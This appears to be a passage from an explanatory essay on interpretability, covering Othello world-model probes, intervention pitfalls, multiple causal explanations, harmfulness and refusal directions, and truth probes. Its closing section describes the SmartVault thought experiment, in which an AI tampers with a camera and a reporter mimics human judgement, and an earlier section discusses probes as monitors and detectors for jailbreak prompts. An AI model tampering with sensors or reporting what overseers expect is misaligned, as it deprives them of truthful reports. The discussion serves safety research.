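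Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves from 20 million games. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, and it represented each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols. The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because another model, trained without the games that began with one particular move out of the four possible opening moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time.

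Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of the squares, while the best non-linear probe misclassified only 1.7 per cent. On an untrained network, the non-linear probes misclassified more than 25 per cent, so their accuracy on the trained network depended on what that network had learned. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially non-linear way.

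A different choice of labels changed this conclusion. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. The two sets of labels are related as follows:

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black disc | mine | theirs |
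| White disc | theirs | mine |

Linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with about 75 per cent for linear probes trained on black and white.

Simple algebra explains the gap. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let p be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". Then m = c × p. If the network stores m along a direction, a linear probe can read the colour from it on black's moves, when c = m. On white's moves c = −m, so the same probe gets every disc wrong. A non-linear probe can recover the colour on all moves by multiplying m by p. The high accuracy of Li and colleagues' non-linear probe is therefore compatible with a network that stores only whose turn it is and whether each disc is "mine" or "theirs".

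A researcher who studied only black's moves could not have told whether the variable meant "black" or "mine", because on those moves both labels apply to the same discs. The labels differ when both players' moves are included. A black disc may stay black for ten moves, but it switches between "mine" and "theirs" on every move, and so does the network's variable. Some of the network's attention heads also attend only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves. In hindsight this makes sense, because the rules are the same for both players once the discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs".

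### What edits to the board did

To test whether the network used its board, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose one square, such as a white disc to turn black, and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe reported the new board:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the board the probe reads, B′ is the board they wanted, and L measures the difference. They repeated this at five successive layers, because editing a single layer leaves some of the information that later layers receive unchanged. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed.

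Nanda and colleagues made the same kind of edit by adding a fixed vector for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" to each layer. The table gives the average number of errors per position.

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient edit | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Both kinds of edit made the network choose moves as if the new board were real. This is strong evidence that the network uses what the probes read, but it doesn't favour "mine" over "black". On any single move, making a disc black is the same change as making it either mine or theirs, and gradient descent can find whichever is needed. The simplicity of the vectors does favour "mine", because one vector for each square worked whichever colour was to move.

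A separate variable recorded which discs had just changed colour. Subtracting its direction for one of those discs reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so this variable also affected the predicted moves, though the edit was less precise.

The board representation doesn't fully explain the network's predictions. From about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules are enough when few empty squares are left. Editing the board representation still worked in these late positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. Changing the representation was therefore enough to change the predictions, even though the network may often have had another way to reach them.

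*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, also learned the board's layout and represented it in very similar ways. This makes it less likely that the board representation was a peculiarity of one small network. But as Landau and Keren argued, similarity doesn't establish what the representations refer to.

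### Candidates that predict the same output

An intervention can separate two candidates only if they imply different outputs. In the driving example, turning on the variable labelled "pedestrian" would stop the car whether the variable stood for pedestrians or red lights. A researcher would need a rule that treats pedestrians and red lights differently, such as the one an ambulance follows.

In Othello, no such edit can distinguish "empty" from "not yet played". Outside the four central squares, which start the game filled, a square is empty exactly when nobody has played there. "Empty" describes the board and "not yet played" describes the list of moves, but both imply the same legal moves. The network seems to compute this variable from the list. In its first layer, attention heads pass on which moves have occurred, and the signal they write points nearly opposite to the probe's "empty"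 direction, with an average cosine of −0.86. Removing a disc by pushing along the "empty" direction worked almost perfectly, as expected under either description.

### States that never occur naturally

An intervention can also put the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. The response may then show how the network handles a strange state instead of what the variable normally does. Li and colleagues tested this with 1,000 edits to boards that no legal game can reach. The average error was 0.06, slightly lower than for reachable boards, so the board representation still worked outside the games the network had seen.

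Interchange interventions reduce the problem because the new value comes from a real run, but they don't remove it. For example, a network might have two activations, a and b. Activation a is 1 for black animals and 0 for white ones, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use b, but b is 0 for every ordinary picture. The network gets its information about colour from somewhere else.

Suppose that a researcher has chosen the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes a and b equally. Her source is a black animal, with activations (1, 0), and her base is a white one, with (0, 0). The source's position along v is about 0.71 and the base's is 0. Moving the source's position into the base run gives

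(0, 0) + 0.71 × v = (0.5, 0.5)

so b is now 0.5, and the output may change as if the animal had turned black. The value 0.71 is perfectly ordinary, but the combination (0.5, 0.5) never occurs. If she had swapped only a, nothing would have happened.

Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute over such dormant pathways. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions can activate them and so misrepresent the mechanism at work. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that an explanation found with distributed alignment search can still be used to predict and control the network's behaviour. That is a good defence if the goal is control, but anyone who wants to know what the network represents still has to check whether the pathway is active on ordinary inputs.

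A variable may matter even if editing it has no effect, because other layers may still contain the original information, or later layers may undo the edit. Editing too few layers left the Othello network's predictions largely unchanged, even though the network used its internal representation of the board to make them.

### Probe scores that the next word doesn't depend on

A language model may represent something internally that doesn't appear in its output. For example, if a report quotes an abusive message and then continues "The platform…", "removed" is a reasonable prediction. A probe for toxicity may detect the abuse, but the next word depends mainly on what platforms do with such messages.

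Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, tested whether the two can come apart. They replaced parts of Gemma-2-2B with transcoders, which are trained to reproduce the output of a layer's main non-linear component from a small number of active features. They then traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the model's preferred next token, a word or piece of a word. Each trace gave a graph of features. Finally, they ablated the features that appeared in only one of the graphs, or in both. The results for two of their four concepts were as follows:

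| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| In the probe's graph only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| In the token's graph only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing one set of features cut the probe's score by more than half but never changed the next token. Removing the other set always changed the token but barely affected the score. Across all four concepts, which also included sentiment and reasoning, removing the features found only in the token's graph changed the token in 92 to 100 per cent of cases.

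The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where the features that appeared in both graphs had by far the largest effect on the score. In a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe had almost no effect on the truthfulness score, so that part of the result did not replicate.

Some separation was likely from the start because Palit and colleagues chose features that contributed to one target and not the other, and removing the main contributors to a token would be expected to change the token. Behaviour also includes more than the next token. A toxicity signal that doesn't affect the word "removed" could still influence a judgement about the message two sentences later. The experiment does show that a probe's score can fall sharply while the model's immediate answer stays the same. A probe used as a monitor should therefore come with evidence that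 the behaviour of interest depends on what the probe measures.

### Steering one known concept at a time

The four-concept experiment by Mueller and colleagues is a similar warning about sparse autoencoders. Most of the autoencoders' features correlated with only one of the four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain), so one might expect changing such a feature to change only that concept.

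To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the feature that best matched each concept and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. Probes on the model's final layer measured the effect on every concept. They defined a feature's selectivity as

selectivity = |effect on its own concept| / (sum of the |effects| on the other concepts)

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and how strongly the concepts were correlated in training. For a feature that stands for the science domain, the denominator contains seven side effects, on two voices, two tenses and three sentiments. A selectivity of 0.29, the average for one standard autoencoder, would mean that these side effects were on average about half as large as the intended effect. Some individual features were much more selective.

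The features didn't interfere with each other: when Mueller and colleagues steered two at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. Each feature affected several concepts on its own. This may be because the features that detect a concept in the input are different from those that control it in the output, as Arad and colleagues found in 2025.

The experiment used strong edits and relied on further probes to measure the outcome, and either could exaggerate the side effects. Even so, the results show why it is worth measuring the concepts that should have stayed the same. If the experiment had measured only the intended concept, most of the features would have looked like good ways to control it.

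### Many explanations for one network

Even if the interventions work as predicted, a different explanation might pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues looked for such explanations by training networks so small that they could check a huge number of possibilities. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that give all the right answers without the rest, and found 85. They then looked for ways to describe each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. In a second search, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate variables. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, including at least one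 for each algorithm.

Such a choice can arise when two neurons each have an activation of 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of two inputs are on. Someone could call the first neuron "at least one" and the second "both", and explain the network's answer as "at least one but not both". Swapping the names gives an explanation that fits all four input combinations equally well. The two explanations conflict because they put yes-or-no labels on neurons that both count the inputs. Méloux and colleagues allowed only binary variables, so some of the explanations they counted may be partial descriptions of a single variable with more than two values.

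As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit description. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. This resembles the effect of a second task on reasoning shortcuts, except that here the weights are already fixed and the ambiguity is in how to describe them.

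It is unclear how far these results apply to large language models, because nobody could list all the explanations of one. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

They consider several responses. One is to stop requiring a single explanation and accept any that lets people predict or control the network. Another is to prefer the smallest circuit, but in their experiments this didn't narrow the candidates to one, and one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Researchers could also require full causal abstraction, or require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. Finally, it may be unreasonable to expect a unique explanation,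 since physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions.

The practical response is weaker when the question is what a variable refers to. If "at least one" and "both" each allow perfect control on the inputs tested, someone who needs only control can pick either, but someone who names the neuron is making a claim about inputs and uses she may not have tested. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet will reveal the difference. Similarly, a new kind of test may distinguish explanations that the available tests can't.

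### Mapping any network to any algorithm

Allowing nonlinear maps can create an even more serious problem. Researchers usually look for an algorithm's variables with linear maps, such as the rotation in the shapes-and-faces puzzle, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require maps to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any map is allowed, then under reasonable assumptions every neural network can be mapped to every algorithm. In Geiger and colleagues' summary, the assumptions are that the network gives the right answers for the task, is large enough to hold the algorithm, and has layers that lose almost no information.

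A map can supply a variable that the system doesn't hold. In the shapes-and-faces puzzle, suppose one component, D₁, records whether the shapes match, and another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No component records whether the faces match, but an observer can calculate it because the faces match exactly when D₁ = D₂. If she treats this result as B₂, the circuit appears to follow the original algorithm. But to imitate a change in B₁, she sometimes has to rewrite the rule that computes D₂, because changing a stored value isn't enough.

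With unrestricted maps, far more of the apparent match can come from the map the observer chooses, as with the complicated decoder that would find cats in the retina's signals. The theorem goes further because the map must also match the effects of interventions. The result resembles Armstrong's waterfall, which seemed to match a guard's beliefs only because the observer defined the match to fit.

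Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma. Restricting the test to linear maps relies on an assumption about how networks encode information, but without that restriction researchers have no principled way to decide how complex a map to accept for a better fit.

Othello is a mild example of how a non-linear probe's extra freedom can hide the better names for a network's variables. A non-linear probe made "black" and "white" look like the network's own variables, and the linear restriction led to the better names. But linearity can't always settle which name to use. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron equal to the squared distance between two objects. The network represents squared distance linearly and distance non-linearly. Squared distance may be the more natural description for the network because the force depends on it, even if people would look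 for distance first. Some small recurrent networks also store sequences in ways that no linear map captures, although Geiger and colleagues know of no such example for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still defend causal abstraction. They grant that a network implements every algorithm to which it can be mapped, since each map in principle allows control over the network, but they deny that each of these algorithms explains what the network does. They report that the maps behind the theorem are extremely complex, and that even flexible neural networks failed to learn them in some of Sutter and colleagues' experiments.

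Geiger and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it predicts behaviour on new inputs. If a child solves the puzzle by comparing shapes and then comparing faces, she should also be able to solve it with arrows in place of the faces, provided she can tell up from down. A map fitted closely to the original shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task. One task was to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and the altered version used a different currency.

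The same test applies to the names of the Othello variables. A researcher who fitted a linear direction for "black" using only black's moves could edit discs successfully on all of those moves and get a high IIA. On white's moves, pushing a disc towards "black" would make the network treat it as white, as expected if the direction represents "mine".

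## Looking at the related concepts inside the network

"Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" apply in the same ordinary situations, so pictures of rabbits can't show which of them a variable stands for. Intervening on the variable doesn't help either if both interpretations predict the same output. In such cases, Armstrong suggests looking at other variables in the same system. Suppose a speaker of Quine's unknown language has an internal variable G that is active whenever she says "gavagai". She may also have a variable P for "part of an animal" and a variable U for "undetached". If P and U are active whenever G is, this pattern favours "undetached rabbit part". If G is often active without them, "rabbit" is the better name.

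The test assumes that a variable for a complex concept comes with variables for its components. This is plausible for a phrase someone has just put together, but a familiar concept may work as a single unit, as when people think of a bicycle without thinking of pedals. "Part" might be somewhat active even for the plain concept "rabbit", because rabbits have parts. The evidence is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how P behaves with other concepts.

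### Fur, plates and two uncertain names

*syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified* gives a second example, in which the relation between two variables is a probability. An agent has the variables "gavagai" and "snark". An observer suspects that "gavagai" means either "rabbit" or "cooked meal", and that "snark" means "fur". If the agent gives "snark" a probability close to 1 when "gavagai" is present, "gavagai" probably means "rabbit". If that probability is close to 0, "gavagai" probably means "cooked meal". Armstrong counts this as evidence about the outside world because the agent learned its probabilities from that world, where rabbits have fur.

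The strength of the evidence depends on how sure the observer is of what "snark" means. Suppose she thinks "rabbit" and "cooked meal" are equally likely, and that "snark" has an 80 per cent chance of meaning "fur" and a 20 per cent chance of meaning "plate". She then finds that p is close to 1.

| "Gavagai" | "Snark" | Probability before | Expected p | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | Fur | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
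| Rabbit | Plate | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooked meal | Fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooked meal | Plate | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The probability of "rabbit" rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the same as her confidence in "fur". If she had been undecided between "fur" and "plate", the probability would have stayed at 50 per cent. She would have learned only that the two names are either both right or both wrong.

### Running the test on a network

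For a language model with a variable G, the test could go as follows:

1. List related concepts on which the candidates differ. "Part" and "undetached" are two, and number is a third, since one rabbit has many parts.
2. Find a variable for each related concept using material that has nothing to do with rabbits. A probe for "part" could learn from handles and cups, or chapters and books.
3. Check each probe on words it has not seen, including animal parts such as "paw".
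4. Record how often each related variable is active when G is, and compare this with words whose meanings are known.

The third step guards against a probe that has merely memorised which words belong to which class. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard control for this. It gives each word a random label, trains a second probe on those labels, and subtracts the second probe's score from the real probe's.

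The fourth step deals with concepts that are active together only because their subjects often appear in the same sentences. Sentences about rabbits often mention ears and paws, so P may be active near G even if G means "rabbit". To test for this, the researcher can replace "gavagai" with other words. Suppose P is active in 60 per cent of the sentences with "gavagai", 58 per cent when "fox" replaces it, and 95 per cent when "paw" does. Then the rest of the sentence accounts for nearly all of the 60 per cent, which is therefore little evidence that G means "part". She can also use plain sentences that mention no body parts.

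Besides intervening on a related variable to find out whether the network uses it, a researcher can check whether the network's errors are sensitive to it. Wang and colleagues measure

share = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

where g is the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activations, and the columns of U are the perpendicular directions that span a concept. They compare this share with what random directions would give, and then with the result for the random-label probe. In Pythia-1B, a small language model, about 90 per cent of the measurements from the 64th training step onwards exceeded those for the random-label probes. One of their twelve concepts, a statistic about three-token sequences, stayed close to them throughout training.

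### Harmfulness and refusal

Chatbots learn to refuse harmful requests, so "this request is harmful" and "the reply will be a refusal" are true of nearly the same requests. Earlier researchers had found a direction that controls refusal, and many assumed it also encoded harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for a separate variable for harmfulness in three chat models.

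They used harmful requests that the models had accepted and harmless ones that they had refused. For each, they read the activations at two points: the end of the user's request, and the end of the fixed markers that the chat format inserts before the reply. They then calculated

s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless)

where h is the activation vector for the request and each μ is the average for ordinary requests of that kind. At the end of the request, the accepted harmful requests were mostly closer to the refused harmful ones, so the grouping followed harmfulness. At the end of the markers, they were closer to the accepted harmless ones, so the grouping followed refusal. The refused harmless requests showed the same reversal.

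Zhao and colleagues extracted a direction at each point. In Llama-2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, yet pushing a model along either could make it refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the refusal rate reached 94 per cent with the harmfulness direction and 100 per cent with the refusal direction, so counting refusals couldn't distinguish the two.

To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No". Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answers to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". This is much better evidence for two separate variables than the low cosine similarity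 between the directions.

The evidence for the name "harmful" is weaker than the evidence for the separation. "Forbidden by the developer" would fit most of the same requests, and the variable also seems to depend more on how somebody presents a request than a pure measure of harm should. Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score into a detector and tested it on prompts that had evaded a model's refusals. In Qwen2, it detected 75 per cent of the harmful requests that used persuasion but only 53.5 per cent of those placed inside an elaborate template. A dedicated safety classifier detected 17.8 per cent of the persuasion requests and 91.4 per cent of the template requests.

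Other groups have since reported a similar separation. *HARC* (2026) finds that the similarity of the two directions varies with depth and is lowest in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It reports the same structure in five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compares the direction for harm in a multilingual model with the change in activations that accompanies a refusal, and finds a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 in every layer.

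How small a cosine must be to be informative depends on how many dimensions the activations vary in. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that just before the reply begins, the activations of four models vary in effectively 8 to 15 dimensions, although they contain thousands of numbers. In OLMo-3, the directions for refusing and for moral judgement had a cosine of 0.10 at that point, which Reblitz-Richardson interprets as active separation. But in 15 equally important dimensions, two random directions have a cosine between -0.10 and 0.10 nearly three times in ten, so the result would also be unsurprising if the two directions had no particular relation.

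High cosines can also be misleading. In GPT-OSS-20B, the directions for harm and refusal had a cosine of 0.977 at the end of the request, because Reblitz-Richardson had built them from overlapping sets of examples. In the model's written reasoning, where the overlap was smaller, the cosine was 0.49. The steering results need similar care, since pushing Llama-3.1-8B along the harm direction at first reversed 23 per cent of its answers to a question about harm, but none in a repeat that used pushes of equal size and a random direction for comparison. In a larger Qwen model, the push reversed 33 per cent.

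The variables connected to refusal may also differ between models. Reblitz-Richardson copied moral content between matched requests and measured how much of a full swap's effect this reproduced. In OLMo-3, it reproduced 66 per cent of the effect on moral judgement but only 24 per cent of the effect on refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 79 and 85 per cent. This suggests that refusal depends on a narrow signal of harm in OLMo-3 and on broader moral content in Llama. However, the OLMo-3 experiment had only 42 pairs of requests, and the confidence interval for a related measure of the gap included zero.

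The name "refusal" may be too coarse. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) took a direction from refusals of harmful content and added it while Gemma-2-9B responded to questions about itself that it already refused. The model still refused, but in the language it uses to refuse harmful requests. The direction therefore carries information about the style of a refusal as well as the decision to refuse.

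### What related probes share

Researchers also compare the angles between probes to try to learn how a model organises a subject. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes on a small OLMo model, one for each kind of moral concern in a psychological theory: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe was trained on 32 moral sentences and 32 matched neutral ones. The average cosine between two probes was 0.26, which suggests that the six directions have something moral in common.

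The similarity between probes depends on how they are built. Six probes for non-moral properties such as tense and topic, built in the same way as the moral probes, had an average cosine of 0.013. When six non-moral probes shared a single set of neutral sentences, the average was 0.53, twice that of the moral probes.

A simple model explains the rise. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average activations for two unrelated concepts, and m₀ the average for the neutral sentences. Suppose all three are perpendicular and have length 1. The probe directions are m₁ − m₀ and m₂ − m₀, so

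cosine = (m₁ − m₀)·(m₂ − m₀) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2

The two concepts have nothing in common, but both probes contain −m₀. A researcher who trained the probes for "gavagai" and "part" against the same neutral sentences could therefore find a strong relation that came from those shared sentences rather than from the network.

Reblitz-Richardson notes that even with matched sentences, the common element might be emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be emotional. The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and the other three another. The probes didn't show this grouping. But six items can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test couldn't have reached the usual threshold for significance.

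### Feature splitting and absorption

A researcher could look for the related variables with a sparse autoencoder instead of training a probe for each, but two common faults of autoencoders then affect the test. In feature splitting, an autoencoder divides one concept among several narrower features, such as "body part", "machine part" and "part of a story". In feature absorption, a feature for a general concept fails to activate in some of the cases it should cover, because a more specific feature activates instead.

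Absorption results from the penalty used to keep most features at zero. Suppose the network represents "part" along a direction p and "ear" along a direction e, which are perpendicular and have length 1. Every ear is a part, so the activations for an ear are p + e. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction gives both a value of 1, so a penalty equal to the sum of the values is 2. But a single "ear" feature that points along (p + e)/√2 can reproduce the same activations with a value of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty. The "part" feature then activates for handles and chapters but not for ears.

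Either fault could make the interpretation "undetached rabbit part" look wrong when it is right. If the "gavagai" feature has absorbed the direction for "part", the general "part" feature will be inactive. If the researcher found her "part" feature using cup handles, it may respond only to parts of manufactured objects.

The opposite error is also possible, because networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. As Grindrod (2026) explains in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, this means the directions for different concepts can't all be perpendicular, so activating one slightly activates others. A weak response from "undetached" when G is active may just be this interference.

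The researcher can also test the "part" feature on words with known meanings. If it is off for "paw" and "tail", its being off for "gavagai" is not evidence either way. Another check is to measure the activations along p directly. In the example, an ear has a position of 1 along p even though the "part" feature is off, and the "ear" feature's own direction has a cosine of 0.71 with p. Changing the size of the autoencoder is less reliable. Chanin and colleagues found that small autoencoders blend correlated concepts, while large ones have the spare features that make splitting and absorption possible.

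### Matching colours by their relations

Every version of the test so far has required the observer to know what some of the network's variables stand for. Research on colour suggests that in a rich enough domain, the relations among the variables might be enough to identify what each one stands for.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared colour words in three text-only models with CIELAB, a colour space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They ranked all pairs of 18 common colour words by similarity, once in each model and once in CIELAB. For BERT, the rank correlation reached a modest 0.26, but shuffling the colours removed any significant correlation.

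Simple counts of which words occur near each other reached up to 0.17. In a second test, Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from the words to the colour space and subtracted the score for shuffled colours. The best results were 0.76 for BERT and 0.72 for the counts, so much of the structure comes from ordinary patterns of word use.

A correlation of this kind assumes that the model's "red" should be compared with the red that people see. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, removed this assumption. They collected ratings of how different 93 colours are from each other, by people and by GPT models, and then discarded the names. In simplified form, their method looks for the pairing π that minimises

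Σ (D_ij − D′_π(i)π(j))²

where D_ij is the difference between colours i and j in the people's ratings, and D′ holds the corresponding differences in the other set. The names served only to check the result.

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

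Guessing would match about 1 per cent of the colours correctly. GPT-4's relations between colours were nearly enough to identify each one, while CIELAB's were not, although both correlated similarly with people's judgements. A high correlation can evidently come from broad groups of similar colours, even when the relations don't determine which colour is which.

These were the models' written ratings of colour codes, so they don't show how the activations are arranged. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) looked inside text-only models and found a compact arrangement of colours that is partly the same across languages. This arrangement matches perceived colour only weakly, with the best match in the middle layers. It may reflect how people talk about colours more than how colours look.

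### Turning the compass

The colours could be matched because their relations are irregular. The relations among the four main compass directions, by contrast, are symmetrical. Suppose a network has a variable for each direction, a, b, c and d, and an observer wants to know which is which.

| What the observer knows | Ways to name the variables |
|---|---|
| Only that they are the four directions | 24 |
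| Also that a is opposite c, and b is opposite d | 8 |
| Also that b is clockwise from a, c from b, and d from c | 4 |
| Also that a is north | 1 |

The four namings in the third row correspond to the four positions of a compass card as it turns. If she calls a "east" instead of "north", b becomes "south", c becomes "west" and d becomes "north", and every statement about opposites and clockwise neighbours is still true. She can't find out which of the four is right by studying these relations further. She needs a link to something outside, such as a case in which a is active and the way ahead is north. The third row also applies only if she can distinguish the network's "clockwise" from its "anticlockwise". If she can't, a mirror image fits as well.

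Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, ran nearly this experiment on GPT-3. They gave it small text grids, each with a 1 in one cell and a direction as its label, and then asked about directions missing from the examples. In some versions they rotated all the labels, so "north" might mean right and "east" down. In others they assigned the labels at random, which destroyed the relations between them.

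| Domain | True labels | Rotated labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

The table gives the share of correct first answers. Guessing among the eight compass directions would give 13 per cent. Much smaller GPT-2 models did no better than that, or only slightly better, under any labelling. GPT-3 did about as well when "north" pointed the wrong way, so it could use the relations between directions and take their orientation from the examples in the prompt, without relying on the true orientation. Patel and Pavlick included the rotations to rule out memorised answers, but the result also illustrates why relations alone don't determine which name belongs to which direction.

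Adding more concepts removes some symmetries. In English text, "north" occurs with "Arctic" and "east" with "sunrise", so a rotated naming no longer fits. But this helps only if the observer already knows which variables mean "Arctic" and "sunrise". If she renames those too, she can restore the fit, much as Putnam did with cats and cherries. Even the successful match for 93 colours relied on knowing that both sets of ratings were about colours. Another subject with the same pattern of similarities would have matched equally well.

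Some philosophers would reply that the relations are the meaning. Grindrod defends a view on which language models capture a word's meaning through its closeness to other words, and two models represent a word's meaning similarly to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both. On this view, turning the compass card makes no difference to how a model represents meaning. But someone predicting which way a robot will go when its "north" variable is active still needs to know how the card is turned.

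### The link from the variable to the world

Armstrong accepts that the internal web does not affect the connection between G and external variables. He defines G as a symbol for whatever it predicts. In ordinary situations, G predicts "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" equally well, and finding that P and U are active doesn't change either prediction. He therefore treats the two terms as synonyms with respect to the outside world, even if a speaker's internal web favours one of them.

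The test instead tells us about how the network organises what it has learned. Whether this bears on reference depends on the theory of content. It is irrelevant on an informational theory as long as the two candidates coincide. It matters more if content depends on the best interpretation of the whole system, or on the profile of distinctions and inferences that Rhee describes.

Whichever theory is right, a researcher can use the result to predict what the network will do when it combines G with other concepts. Armstrong points out that people can use language to discuss things they have never encountered, and so might discover that somebody's "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part". A researcher could describe a field with one rabbit to a language model and ask how many gavagai there are. If G works together with the variables for "part", the answer should be more than one. Quine could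 still save either translation by reinterpreting the word for "one", but that is harder to accept if the researcher has already seen the model use the same word correctly for stones and cups.

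## Truth probes and their rival interpretations

A linear probe can separate many true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Researchers hope to use such probes on questions whose answers they don't know, and to catch models that assert things they internally represent as false. Both uses depend on whether the probe's direction represents truth or something that correlated with truth in the statements used to fit the probe.

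Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that fitting a probe requires statements that people can label with confidence, which excludes debatable ones such as "France is hexagonal". Among the remaining statements, truth nearly always coincides with other properties.

| Candidate | A case where it differs from truth |
|---|---|
| Widely believed | "Bulls hate the colour red" is false, but many people believe it |
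| Probable as text | "Paris is not the capital of Peru" is true, but hardly anyone writes it |
| Believed by the speaker portrayed | "The Sun goes round the Earth", said by a medieval astronomer in a novel |
| Likely to be marked true by the labeller | "Humans have five senses", which many labellers would accept although people also sense balance and temperature |

One data set that researchers have used to train truth probes includes a sentence about the five senses. Properties such as "true and easy to verify online" or "true or believed by most Westerners" would fit settled statements about as well as truth does.

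### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, built a thought experiment around the labeller. An AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond. Its predictor receives camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. For some actions, the footage might look good only because they tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere.

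The engineers therefore train a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on situations simple enough for people to label. At least two very different reporters would do well:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's state into human terms. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator looks for the diamond among those points and reports where it is.
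- The human simulator takes the footage and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that.

Whenever people judge the situation correctly, the two reporters give the same answer, so their training loss is identical, just as it was whether the engineers labelled the black cats and white dogs by species or by colour. If a labeller makes a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

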